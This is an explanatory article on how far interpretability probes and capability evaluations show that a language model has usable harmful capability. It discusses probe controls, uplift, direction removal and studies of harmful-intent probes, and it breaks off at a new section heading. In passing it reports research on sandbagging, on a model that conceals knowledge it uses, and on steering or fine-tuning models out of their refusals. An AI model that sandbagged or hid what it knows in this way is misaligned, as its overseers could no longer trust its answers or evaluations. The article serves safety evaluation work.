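# Whether interpretability probes and capability evaluations show that a model has usable harmful capability

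## What probes and capability evaluations measure, and what counts as usable harmful capability

Large language models, the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to predict text and absorb a great deal of science and computer code in training. Developers, researchers and governments therefore check them for knowledge and skills that could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. Interpretability researchers examine a model's internal states, often with small classifiers called probes, to find out what information those states carry. Evaluators instead give the model questions or tasks and score its answers. Neither kind of result alone shows that anybody could do harm with the model that they could not have done without it, though headlines and risk reports may present either as proof that a model is dangerous.

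### Activations, probes and features

A language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers for every token (a word or part of a word) it processes. Fairly simple arithmetic can recover a lot of information that people can't see by looking at these numbers. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a harmless example, in which researchers recovered a sentence's subject, verb and object with high accuracy from the activations at its final full stop.

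A probe is a small classifier or regressor that researchers train on a model's activations to predict some property of the text. The property might be whether a sentence is grammatical, as in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026). Researchers feed the model labelled grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and save the activations *h* at the last token of each. They then fit a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), a number between 0 and 1, is high for the grammatical sentences and low for the others. Fitting the probe doesn't change the language model. Researchers judge the probe by how well the same *w* and *b* work on sentences left out of the fitting, and they often work well. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe by Bürger and colleagues that sorts true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy, using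 activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, a small open model.

A successful probe shows that information can be decoded from a model's activations. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) hold that probing alone shows nothing more. The information may be left over from earlier processing, and the later layers that produce the answer may not use it. The survey recommends probes for generating hypotheses and for early triage, and lists judging a model's safety from probe results among the inappropriate uses.

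A feature is a direction in activation space that responds to an interpretable concept. If a layer computes 4,000 numbers, its activations are a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, and a direction is a fixed set of weights for combining those numbers into a single score. A model would have a feature for the colour blue if one of these scores rose whenever a text mentioned blue and stayed near zero otherwise. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct each list of activations from a few directions in a very large set. Unlike a probe, an autoencoder is trained without labels, so someone has to work out afterwards what each direction responds to.

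Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition of "feature", under which turning the signal up or down must also change what the model does. For blue, it must push the text towards or away from blue things. They warn that many of the directions autoencoders extract may have no such effect. Changing an internal signal and observing the model's behaviour is a causal test.

### What a model can do, what it will do, and what reaches the user

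A capability evaluation tests how well a model can do a task, and the score depends on how the evaluator runs the test. On a set of two hundred school algebra problems, a model that gets 60% right when it must answer at once might get 90% with room to write out its working, and more with a calculator. Elicitation is the prompting, tools or further training that an evaluator uses to bring out a model's best performance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's elicitation policy, which calls for the strongest system settings, the best scaffolds available (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses on safety grounds. Even then, the developer regards the result as a lower bound on the model's capability.

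A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a harmful capability. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), current tests are not yet good enough to rule out a given harmful capability. A high score is better evidence that the model has the capability, though a model can also score high by memorizing answers if the test questions were in its training data.

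Willingness is separate from capability. A model's refusal to answer reflects its policy and doesn't show whether it knows the answer. Some tests are designed to measure willingness. *PropensityBench* (2025), for example, gives an AI agent (a model that acts through tools) simulated high-risk tools in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, puts it under pressure, and records whether it uses them. Because the simulated tools supply the capability, a bad result shows what the agent chose to do, but not whether it could have done anything dangerous with its own skills.

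Most people use a model through a product, in which a company adds its own instructions, filters that screen requests and replies, rules about who may hold an account, and sometimes tools such as web search. A test result therefore applies to the model alone or to the product, depending on which was tested. Customers of the online service have to get past the company's filters, but anyone who downloads the model's weights, the numbers that define it, does not. However, a product with web search may do more than the model alone.

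Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, tested twelve commercial models on chemical and biological hazards. They separately scored each model's knowledge with four-option questions, how well the product held to its limits under persistent pressure, and how actionable the text was when the model complied. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in how well they resisted pressure, and the most resistant ones did not write less actionable text when they did comply. Jin and colleagues also counted silent drops, where the service returns nothing, separately from written refusals. The highest rate of silent drops was 78.6%, and counting those as refusals would have credited the model with restraint that came from the filter. The sample of models is small, and the language model that graded the harmful output scored it about 18 points higher on a 100-point scale than three human experts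 did, so the ranking of the models is more trustworthy than their absolute scores.

### Usable by whom, for what, and compared with what

A model has usable harmful capability if, with the access a given actor has to it, it can make that actor more likely to complete a harmful task than they would be without it. Anyone who claims that a model has this capability needs to answer three questions.

Whether a model's harmful capability is usable may depend on who is using the model. Jin and colleagues assume a person with general scientific literacy, no expertise in the field, access to a commercial model and no laboratory. A specialist would gain nothing from basic explanations that help a beginner, but might be able to use a terse hint that the beginner could not follow. The user may also be an AI agent working with little human direction.

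Answering an exam question, drafting a plan and carrying out the plan are different achievements, and most tests of how much a model helps stop well before the last. *FUSE*, for instance, covers the text-based steps and excludes physical execution. Researchers also cannot ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use a proxy task, a harmless task that needs the same skills. How well success on the proxy predicts success on the real task is a separate question.

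Claims about dangerous models most often leave out a comparison with the other resources available to users. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) base their whole argument in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* on this comparison. They want evaluators to measure how much a model increases a user's ability to cause harm beyond what search engines, public documents and ordinary software already allow. They object that red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful output from a model, usually ends once the output appears and rarely measures what a motivated person could have done with a web search. Developers do use comparative language in their own risk thresholds, as when OpenAI refers to "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices. The result of the comparison can also change while the model stays the same, since a new model may add little if other capable models are free to download.

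Uplift is the difference in success between people who have the model and comparable people who have only other resources, usually the internet. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer a ratio, performance with the model divided by performance without it, because it lets readers compare studies that use different scales. But a rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 15% to 75% both give a ratio of 5. The ratio is also infinite when the unaided group scores zero, however few of the aided group succeed, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a flag for a new capability. For someone weighing a risk, the two success rates are more informative than either their difference or their ratio.

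### Five steps from a signal to real help

Neuroscientists and philosophers also distinguish between holding information and using it. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) separate four properties of an internal state. The state may carry information, meaning that it varies with something in the world. The information may be useful, meaning that it bears on the system's goals. It may be in a usable format, so that later parts of the system could read it. And the system may use it, so that the state causally affects what happens next.

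A system can contain information that is hard to extract or that doesn't help with its task. The output of the retina carries the information needed to recognise a cat, but in a form that takes a great deal of further processing. A rat's brain may encode the texture of a maze's walls in an easily readable form, yet this may not help the rat find the food. A linear probe tests for information and its format, and bears on usefulness only through the researcher's choice of what to look for. Baker and colleagues write that to show that a language model really uses a state, researchers must intervene on that state and see a predictable effect on the output. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink its printer had in stock. A walker who finds the way by the map doesn't use that information.

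In all of this "usable" means usable by the rest of the same system. A person who wants to get something done stands further off, so the chain has to be longer. Five claims lie between an internal signal and usable harmful capability:

1. The model represents the information. A probe that predicts it on new texts, and beats sensible controls, would show this. Passing here does not guarantee the next step: Baker and colleagues describe an image network, with training only in naming objects, whose middle layers reveal which way an object is facing although its output layer does not. The information was there, with no sign that the answer drew on it.
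2. The model uses the information. A causal test would show this, if changing the signal changed the behaviour to match. A model can use information and still not state it. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes one whose training led it to write replies that fit a female user while denying, when asked, that it knew the user's gender.
3. The model can express the information. An answer in its own words, with no options to pick from, would show this. But a model might answer every separate question about flour, yeast and ovens and then write a bread recipe that leaves no time for the dough to rise.
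4. The output is correct and complete. Specialists who check every step, or a trial of the instructions on a harmless equivalent, would show this. A flawless bread recipe may still add nothing, because a web search turns up one just as good, or because the reader lacks tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that text conveys badly.
5. The output helps an actor. A comparison of success between people with the model and similar people without it would show this.

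A model can represent much more than it expresses. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested three small open models on about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a given book, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. It also trained a probe to judge from the model's activations whether a proposed answer was right. In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. Yet in 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it. The gap varied considerably between models, and newer and larger ones may behave differently. The result is limited as evidence of hidden danger, because the researchers had to supply the right answer before the probe could recognise it, which does not help a user who lacks the answer.

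Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem because the correct answer is among the options. Jin and colleagues therefore treat their four-option knowledge score as an upper bound on what a model could recall unaided in an open-ended reply.

Evidence for a later step in the chain does not depend on evidence for the earlier ones. If people with a model complete a realistic task far more often than people without it, a probe isn't needed to confirm that the model represents the relevant facts. But finding those facts with a probe does not show that the model would help people complete the task. Tests of the early steps cost less to run.

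### A model with two warning signs

A developer has just finished training a hypothetical model, Model M. A probe on its middle layers identifies texts about hazardous biology with 95% accuracy. The model answers 80% of the questions correctly on a four-option multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, where guessing would give 25%. An official must advise whether the developer should release the model, and with what restrictions.

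A reviewer would probably start by asking whether the probe responds to hazardous content or only to biology vocabulary, and whether altering the signal changes any of the model's answers. She would want testers to rerun the multiple-choice knowledge test without the four answer options and check whether the questions were on the web before training. She would want specialists to read the model's long answers and judge whether the gaps would make a real attempt fail. She would also need to know which version was tested, because a result from a model without refusals means something different from a result from the finished product with its filters.

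She would most want to know who will have access to Model M, and how often those people complete a suitable proxy task with it compared with using only a search engine. Neither of the results she has measures those success rates. She could see the same 95% and 80% whether the model doubles a novice's chance of success or doesn't change it.

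## Reading a probe that detects hazardous concepts

Model M's probe gets 95% of texts right. How much the official can conclude from that depends on how the researchers scored the probe, which labels they gave it, and how else the hazardous texts differed from the harmless ones.

### Fitting a probe and reading its score

A linear probe gives each text a score, *w*·*h* + *b*, where *h* is the layer's activations, *w* is the probe's weights and *b* is a constant. The logistic function, σ(score) = 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns the score into a probability. Suppose a layer has only two activations, and the probe has weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −0.5. A text on anthrax with activations of 1.5 and 0.5 would score 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, which becomes a probability of 0.88. A text on gardening with activations of 0.2 and 0.9 would score 0.4 − 0.9 − 0.5 = −1, which becomes 0.27. With a cut-off of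 0.5, the probe would label the anthrax text hazardous and the gardening text harmless.

To fit the probe, a computer starts from arbitrary weights and calculates a penalty for each labelled text, equal to −ln of the probability the probe assigned to the correct label. The penalty would be 0.13 for the anthrax text, 0.31 for the gardening text, and 4.6 for a text whose correct label got a probability of only 1%. The computer then changes the weights in small steps that lower the average penalty, and stops when further steps no longer lower it.

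A probe with thousands of weights can fit a few hundred texts perfectly by accident, so researchers score it on texts they held back from training. Held-out accuracy is the share of these texts that the probe labels correctly at one cut-off. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) needs no cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hazardous text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, if three hazardous texts score 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3, and three harmless ones score 0.8, −0.5 and −1.9, the hazardous text scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.89.

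Accuracy can change on new data even when AUROC does not. If every score in that example rose by 2, perhaps because the new texts were longer, the AUROC would still be 0.89. But the probe would label all six texts hazardous, and its accuracy would fall from 83% to 50%. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports this kind of problem in probes for harmful requests, where a cut-off chosen on one dataset did not carry over to another.

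The usefulness of a probe as an alarm also depends on how rare hazardous texts are. Suppose Model M's probe correctly classifies 95% of hazardous texts and 95% of harmless ones, and that 100 of every 100,000 user messages are hazardous. It would catch 95 of them and raise about 5,000 false alarms. That many false alarms would be a serious problem for a company screening its customers' messages. For someone who wants to know what the model can do, a more basic problem is that the probe's "hazardous" label may not mean what it appears to mean.

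### What the labels teach a probe to detect

A probe detects whatever separates the two sets of texts that researchers fitted it on. Researchers may have used any of four quite different labels to fit a probe for hazardous content.

| What researchers labelled | An example pair | What success on new texts shows |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | An article on virology and one on medieval trade | The activations differ between subjects |
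| Harmful intent | A request to get into a neighbour's email and a request to reset one's own password | The activations differ between ill-meant and well-meant requests |
| Recognition of danger | A description of a blocked boiler flue and one of a clear flue | The activations differ between dangerous and safe situations |
| Right answer | A correct and an incorrect answer to the same technical question | The activations differ between correct and incorrect answers |

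Only the right-answer label concerns knowledge of how to do something. Most people can tell that a question about cracking safes is probably about crime, but they couldn't open a safe. A language model may likewise recognize a dangerous request without knowing how to carry it out. A model that reliably refuses dangerous requests has to distinguish them from ordinary ones, so a probe for harmful intent ought to work well on a safe model.

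Probes for harmful content often score well. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) reports AUROCs above 0.9 for detecting harmful intent from activations recorded before the model starts its reply. In *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), probes on the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, detected harmful content with F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three benchmarks. (F1 combines the share of a probe's alarms that are correct with the share of harmful texts it catches.) In both studies the labels describe the text, so the probes could have scored just as well even if the model could not carry out any of the requests.

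The probe in *Inside-Out*, by contrast, was trained to judge whether proposed answers to factual questions were correct. A version for Model M would need pairs of correct and subtly wrong answers to expert questions, written in the same style and at similar length. Like the *Inside-Out* probe, it could still only recognise correct answers that somebody else supplied.

### Control tasks and selectivity

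A probe can also score well by learning the task itself. If the activations preserve the identity of each word, a flexible enough probe can memorise a label for every word, and its score then shows very little about what the model has computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They studied ELMo, an early language model, with probes that predicted each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word a random tag and kept it wherever the word occurred, so "cat" might count as a verb in every sentence. Because the tags are random, a probe can only get them right by memorising them.

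Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe reached 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units did almost as well on the random tags (92.8%) as on the real ones (97.3%), so its selectivity was only 4.5. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units lowered accuracy on the real tags only slightly, to 97.2%, and raised selectivity to 16.6.

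Selectivity can also change which layer looks more informative. Linear probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 vs. 31.4 points). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make it easier to identify which word is present.

A probe's size is therefore worth checking. The probes in *Safety Beyond the Interface* have 12.6 million parameters, whereas a linear probe on a layer of 4,000 numbers has 4,001. The paper concludes that safety information is linearly separable in the model, but a probe that large could detect it even if it weren't.

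*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a baseline but objects that the random tags in control tasks make the task unnatural. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it the same tag every time, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) gives a case where selectivity was misleading. A new kind of probe scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task, which made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison. Another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe.

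The method also needs some adapting for hazard probes. The random labels have to follow something that the texts share. If each text appeared only once and got its own random label, no probe could do better than chance on new texts, and the control would be useless. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows one way to tie the labels to a shared property. Its probes predict whether copying an internal state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. The real probes beat these by an average AUROC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another. For Model M, researchers could shuffle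 the hazard labels among texts on the same topic and from the same source.

Barez and colleagues treat high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target property. That inference seems too strong for hazard probes. Comparison with random labels reveals memorising, but a probe can pass that test and still rely on an irrelevant property of the texts that correlates with the label.

### Wording that stands in for harm

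Collections of malicious requests tend to have their own style, which probes can pick up. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested seven open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained probes on the final layer's activations at the last token to distinguish one collection of malicious requests from one collection of ordinary requests. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out requests from the same collections.

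The probes then performed poorly on new collections. They detected between 0% and 30.5% of the malicious requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and between 0.4% and 43.4% of those in a similar set called AdvBench. They labelled 79% to 95% of unfamiliar ordinary instructions correctly, so they were labelling most new text as harmless, whether or not it was. A shifted cut-off, as in the example with six texts, may explain part of the drop. Accuracy figures can't show whether the probes also became worse at ranking malicious requests above ordinary ones.

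Wang and colleagues' other experiments, however, suggest that the probes respond to wording. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases, without access to the models' activations, reached 84% to 100% accuracy on the original collections. The researchers also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, replace the harmful words in malicious requests while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly labelled only 8% to 37% of these requests as harmless. When GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless requests in a different style, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes also raised false alarms on 40% to 80% of innocent questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process.

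When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether requests were harmful, the models answered correctly 96.5% to 100% of the time, much better than the probes did. A bad probe result is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks a concept, and a good result may also be poor evidence that the model has it.

Other researchers have found more stable signals. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports a direction for harmful intent in 12 models that also worked on three benchmarks left out of the fitting, with only 100 labelled examples of each kind. It worked even in models altered to stop them refusing, which suggests that a model can still represent harmful intent after it has stopped refusing harmful requests. But the direction depended on how the researchers extracted the activations. The last token and the maximum over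 all tokens gave directions almost at right angles to each other, and removing one left the other nearly intact, so there may be no single internal signal for harm.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports mixed results. Its probes clearly beat keyword matching on prompts designed to defeat keywords. On an independent set of prompts, they lost much of that advantage and flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Probes for harmful requests probably respond to both meaning and wording, and the balance probably depends on the texts used to fit them. Wang and colleagues' training sets drew each label from a single source, so their probes could easily have relied on differences in wording.

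Another source of error is text that gives the answer away. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examined probes for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), sycophancy and bias. In many test sets, the instructions or the model's written reasoning mention the behaviour openly, so a probe can detect the mention instead of the behaviour itself. Removing this textual evidence lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

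They also trained models to show a behaviour without ever putting it into words. On these models, probes for bias reached an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests. Probes for sandbagging reached 0.51, which is close to chance, compared with 0.89. None of the three behaviours is hazardous knowledge, so the drop could be larger or smaller for probes that detect hazardous concepts, but the same check is easy to run on them. If Model M's probe loses its accuracy once researchers remove the pathogen names and other telltale words, anyone could have got the same result by reading the texts.

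### Bioweapons features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic has looked for hazardous concepts in its Claude 3 Sonnet model without labelling texts in advance. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the model's middle layer. One of the roughly 34 million features in the largest autoencoder responded to text about developing biological weapons. The passages that activated it most strongly read like general articles on the subject, for example on why biological agents are hard to detect.

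Templeton and colleagues did not think that the mere existence of such features should change anyone's view of how dangerous models are. They pointed out that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. The training data of a model trained on a large part of the public internet will mention biological weapons many times, so something inside the model very likely responds to the subject.

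Another of their results shows that a feature's label can mislead. When a user asked how to make an illegal drug, the feature that contributed most to Claude's reply of "I cannot" was a general one for harm, active on texts about drugs, theft and violence. Someone who saw only that this feature was active might have taken it for a warning sign, even though it was helping to produce the refusal. Turning up a different feature, for scam emails, could make Claude write a scam email it would normally refuse to write, but that is a change in willingness rather than capability.

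In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic later compared two classifiers for separating harmful from harmless prompts about bioweapons. One used raw activations, like an ordinary probe, and the other used autoencoder features. The researchers asked readers to treat the results like a colleague's preliminary remarks at a lab meeting.

On prompts translated into other languages or unusual encodings, the feature classifier had an AUROC of 0.96 and the raw-activation classifier 0.90. The raw-activation classifier's classification of a question about recovering from pneumonia also changed when the question was written in text-message spelling. However, the raw-activation classifier did slightly better on a dataset of human-written prompts.

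Bricken and colleagues could see what their classifier relied on because a person can look up what each feature responds to. One feature that counted strongly towards "harmless" responded to a formatting style unrelated to biology. That style happened to occur mostly in harmless examples in the computer-generated training prompts. Further tests showed that the formatting could outweigh a prompt's harmful content, and that the raw-activation classifier had the same weakness, which would have been much harder to spot from its weights alone. Neither classifier measured whether Claude could have answered the harmful prompts correctly.

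### Hazardous words behind a refusal

*DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest of any work to reading out hazardous content from a model as it refuses. The team asked whether two models that refuse equally well can differ in which hazardous concepts are accessible inside them. They started with the 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameter versions of Qwen1.5, an open model from 2024. They safety-trained one copy of each on 1,000 prompts with safe replies. They trained another copy on harmful replies to the same prompts before giving it the same safety training. They repeated the procedure three times for each size.

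By the end, both copies complied with fewer than 0.5% of 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, so their behaviour showed almost nothing about their different histories.

Yang and colleagues used a Jacobian lens, which converts the activations at a middle layer into scores for words. It multiplies the activations by a matrix that estimates how a change at that layer affects the last layer, then applies the model's output stage. They kept the 20 highest-scoring words at each of four points in the reply. A second language model, which was not told which copy the words came from, then labelled each word by its role and whether it was concretely relevant to the request. The researchers counted words that named a harmful goal or a means to it, and kept separate counts for words that identified something as a hazard or belonged to a safety measure.

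The counts are averages over 800 prompts and over the middle and later layers. In the run used to compare readout methods, the copies with harmful training had 0.10 to 0.12 more hazardous words per list of 20 than the copies without it, or roughly one extra word in every eight to ten lists. The average difference over all three runs was lower for every model size. Calculated from the paper's category figures, it was about 0.07 for the smallest model, 0.11 for the middle one and 0.07 for the largest.

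The result also depends on how the researchers turn activations into words. A logit lens, a simpler method, applies the output stage directly to the middle layer, as if it were the last. Yang and colleagues also tried reading both copies with a single Jacobian lens, fitted to the original model before any of their training.

| Readout method in Yang and colleagues | 0.5 billion | 4 billion | 7 billion |
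|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens fitted to each copy | +0.111 | +0.121 | +0.100 |
| Logit lens | −0.006 | +0.052 | +0.035 |
| One Jacobian lens for both copies | +0.136 | +0.302 | +0.242 |

Each figure is the number of extra hazardous words per list of 20 in the copy with harmful training. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the difference is almost six times larger with the shared Jacobian lens than with the logit lens. For the smallest model, the logit lens shows no clear difference. Yang and colleagues take the larger contrasts as evidence that the Jacobian lens is better at detecting hazardous concepts. They may be right, but nobody has an independent measure of the true difference, so the larger number isn't necessarily more accurate. The direction of the difference is more certain than its size, since eight of the nine figures in the table are positive.

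The two copies also responded differently to later training. After another 200 harmful examples, the 4-billion-parameter model with the harmful history complied with 44.8% of the HarmBench requests, and the one without it complied with 32.9%. The figures were 25.4% and 18.5% for the smallest model, and 47.3% and 43.3% for the largest. The largest model's gap is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was 7 to 8 points, and the 4-billion-parameter model's gap had disappeared by 800 examples. In every case the new harmful training had a much bigger effect than the history did, raising both copies from almost no compliance to at least 18.5%.

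An auditor would most like to know whether the word counts predict which models will stop refusing. Yang and colleagues describe a test of this in an appendix, but they report no result there. The test uses 400 separate prompts and a regression on 72 observations, one for each of eight hazard categories in each of nine training runs. The 4-billion-parameter model has both the largest internal difference and the largest early gap in compliance, but with only three model sizes, that could easily be a coincidence.

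One of the paper's cases involves the word "phishing", which means using fake messages to trick people into giving up passwords or money. A 4-billion-parameter model with the harmful history refused a request, and neither the request nor the refusal contained the word, but it appeared in 5 of the 72 Jacobian lens lists for that prompt. After 200 more harmful examples, the model's answer to the same request contained "phishing". Yang and colleagues picked their cases after checking that the word appeared in the later answer, so the cases can't show how often this happens.

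"Phishing" names a type of crime, and a model that understands a request well enough to refuse it may well have that word available. The judging model classed the word as a means of doing harm, but under Yang and colleagues' own scheme it can count as recognition of a hazard, a means of attack or part of a defence, depending on the context. Their human annotators confirmed 107 of 110 words that the judging model had rated as concrete hazards, but they checked only the words' relevance, not their roles.

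Suppose a model refused to give a bread recipe and a lens found "yeast" among its top 20 words. That would not show that the model knew how much yeast to use, how long to let the dough rise or how hot the oven should be. A working plan consists of specific steps in the right order, suited to a particular situation, and a list of single words contains no steps. The later answer containing the word "phishing" doesn't show that the model can write a working plan either. The classifier behind the compliance rates checks only whether a model went along with a request, and a model with half a billion parameters can comply with many requests and still write plans that would fail.

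## Testing whether the model uses and can express what a probe detects

Even a probe with good controls does not show whether Model M uses the hazardous information when it writes an answer, or whether it can put that information into words. Causal tests can show whether the model uses the information. Researchers test whether the model can express it by comparing what a probe detects with what the model writes.

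### Information left over from training

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For one version of the task, they used only sentences whose main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help a network choose an answer. A probe on one of these networks still told past from present tense in new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. When the same kind of network was trained on an equal number of examples in mixed tenses, the probe's accuracy was 82.9%.

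Much of the tense information came from the networks' word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, which the researchers had taken from earlier training on other text. When the embeddings started out random instead, the probes' accuracy fell to between 61% and 63%, still above chance. In an artificial version of the task, networks had to compare the first letters of two strings, and the researchers inserted the letter "c" at random into half the strings. Probes could detect the "c" well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task.

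A large language model learns from text on almost every subject, so most of the information in its activations is probably irrelevant to any particular answer. Information about pathogens could be left over from training and unused, as tense was.

### Removing a direction

One causal test deletes the signal and measures what the model loses. Let *v* be the probe's weights, scaled to length 1. The product *h*·*v* measures how far the activations *h* extend in that direction, and subtracting that part gives

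*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v*

The two-number probe described earlier had weights of 2 and −1, so *v* is about (0.89, −0.45). The anthrax text's activations change from (1.5, 0.5) to (0.5, 1.0), and the gardening text's from (0.2, 0.9) to (0.4, 0.8). The probe now gives both texts the same score, −0.5, but their activations still differ, so a new probe might tell them apart.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, therefore fitted a probe, removed its direction, fitted another probe to what remained, and continued until new probes did hardly better than always choosing the most common label. They tried this on BERT, an early language model that predicts individual words in a sentence. In the main experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so it was right about 94% of the time before they removed anything.

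| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | BERT's accuracy after removal | BERT's accuracy after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
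| Part of speech (45 types) | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relations | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Probes could find the starts and ends of phrases quite well, but BERT predicted words slightly better without that information. Removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 points, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by fewer than 5. BERT's predictions therefore depended on something in the part-of-speech directions. Across all six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how accurately a probe detected a property and how much removing it hurt BERT's predictions.

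The comparison with random directions matters because any large deletion can harm a model. BERT has 768 activations for each word, and removing grammatical relations meant deleting 738 directions. Deleting random directions on that scale did almost as much damage, so most of the collapse is weak evidence that BERT uses grammar.

Removal can also take out other information that lies in the same directions. To check for this, the researchers gave BERT the correct labels back and retrained its output stage. Accuracy recovered fully for the 12 parts of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had also removed other information.

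An average score can hide a large loss on a few items. In a version of the test where BERT could not see the word it was predicting, removing part-of-speech information cut its accuracy from 78% to 4% on conjunctions such as "and", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. A test of a hazard direction would need questions that depend on the hazardous information, along with ordinary questions to detect general damage. If removing the direction lowered Model M's score on questions about dangerous pathogens but not on other biology questions, and removing random directions had no such effect, the official would have good evidence that the model uses the hazard direction.

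A null result is harder to interpret, because it may not hold under other conditions. Information about phrase boundaries seemed useless when the word was visible to BERT but helped slightly when the word was hidden. With the word hidden, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing information about where they end lowered it to 56.2%. Both drops were slightly larger than those from random removal. The effect was larger when the researchers removed the information from some of the middle layers, which suggests that BERT mostly uses it before the last layer.

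Later layers may also restore information deleted from an earlier one. When the researchers deleted part-of-speech information from one of the first seven of BERT's twelve layers, probes on the following layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. Projection removes only what a linear probe can read, so the later layers may have rebuilt the signal from what was left or from the surrounding words. If a model's behavior doesn't change after a deletion, the model may not use the signal, or it may have recovered the same information elsewhere.

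### Fifty-five directions for harm

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a separate probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each of 55 categories of harmful content, including weapons, data theft and employment scams. The probes averaged 90% accuracy on held-out data. After the researchers removed each probe's direction from the activations, new probes trained on what remained still averaged 87%, so removing one direction per category left most of the signal readable.

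They then removed all 55 directions at five layers and gave the model 100 harmful requests. A second model, trained to detect harmful text, classified 91 of the replies as safe, compared with 89 before the removal. The first model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 55% to 51%.

A change of two replies in 100 is too small to mean much. Shah and colleagues suggest that the signal the new probes found may explain why so little changed. It's also unclear whether the number should have risen or fallen. A model might use a harm signal to write harmful text, in which case removing the signal should make replies safer. Or it might use the signal to recognise requests it ought to refuse, as Claude did with its general harm feature, in which case removing it should make replies less safe. The two effects could also cancel out.

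There is also some doubt about what the 55 probes detected. Their directions were nearly parallel, with one shared direction accounting for at least 95% of the variation among them in all but one layer. Shah and colleagues take this as a sign that the model represents many kinds of harm in a similar way. But every probe had to separate harmful prompts from the same set of ordinary ones, so the shared direction might partly reflect some difference other than harm between the harmful prompts and that set.

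The researchers also listed the words that scored highest on some of the probes. The lists for weapons at one layer and data theft at another shared nine of their ten words, including "the", "Halifax" and "spokesman". Even a large causal effect from directions like these would reveal little about weapons in particular.

### Adding a direction

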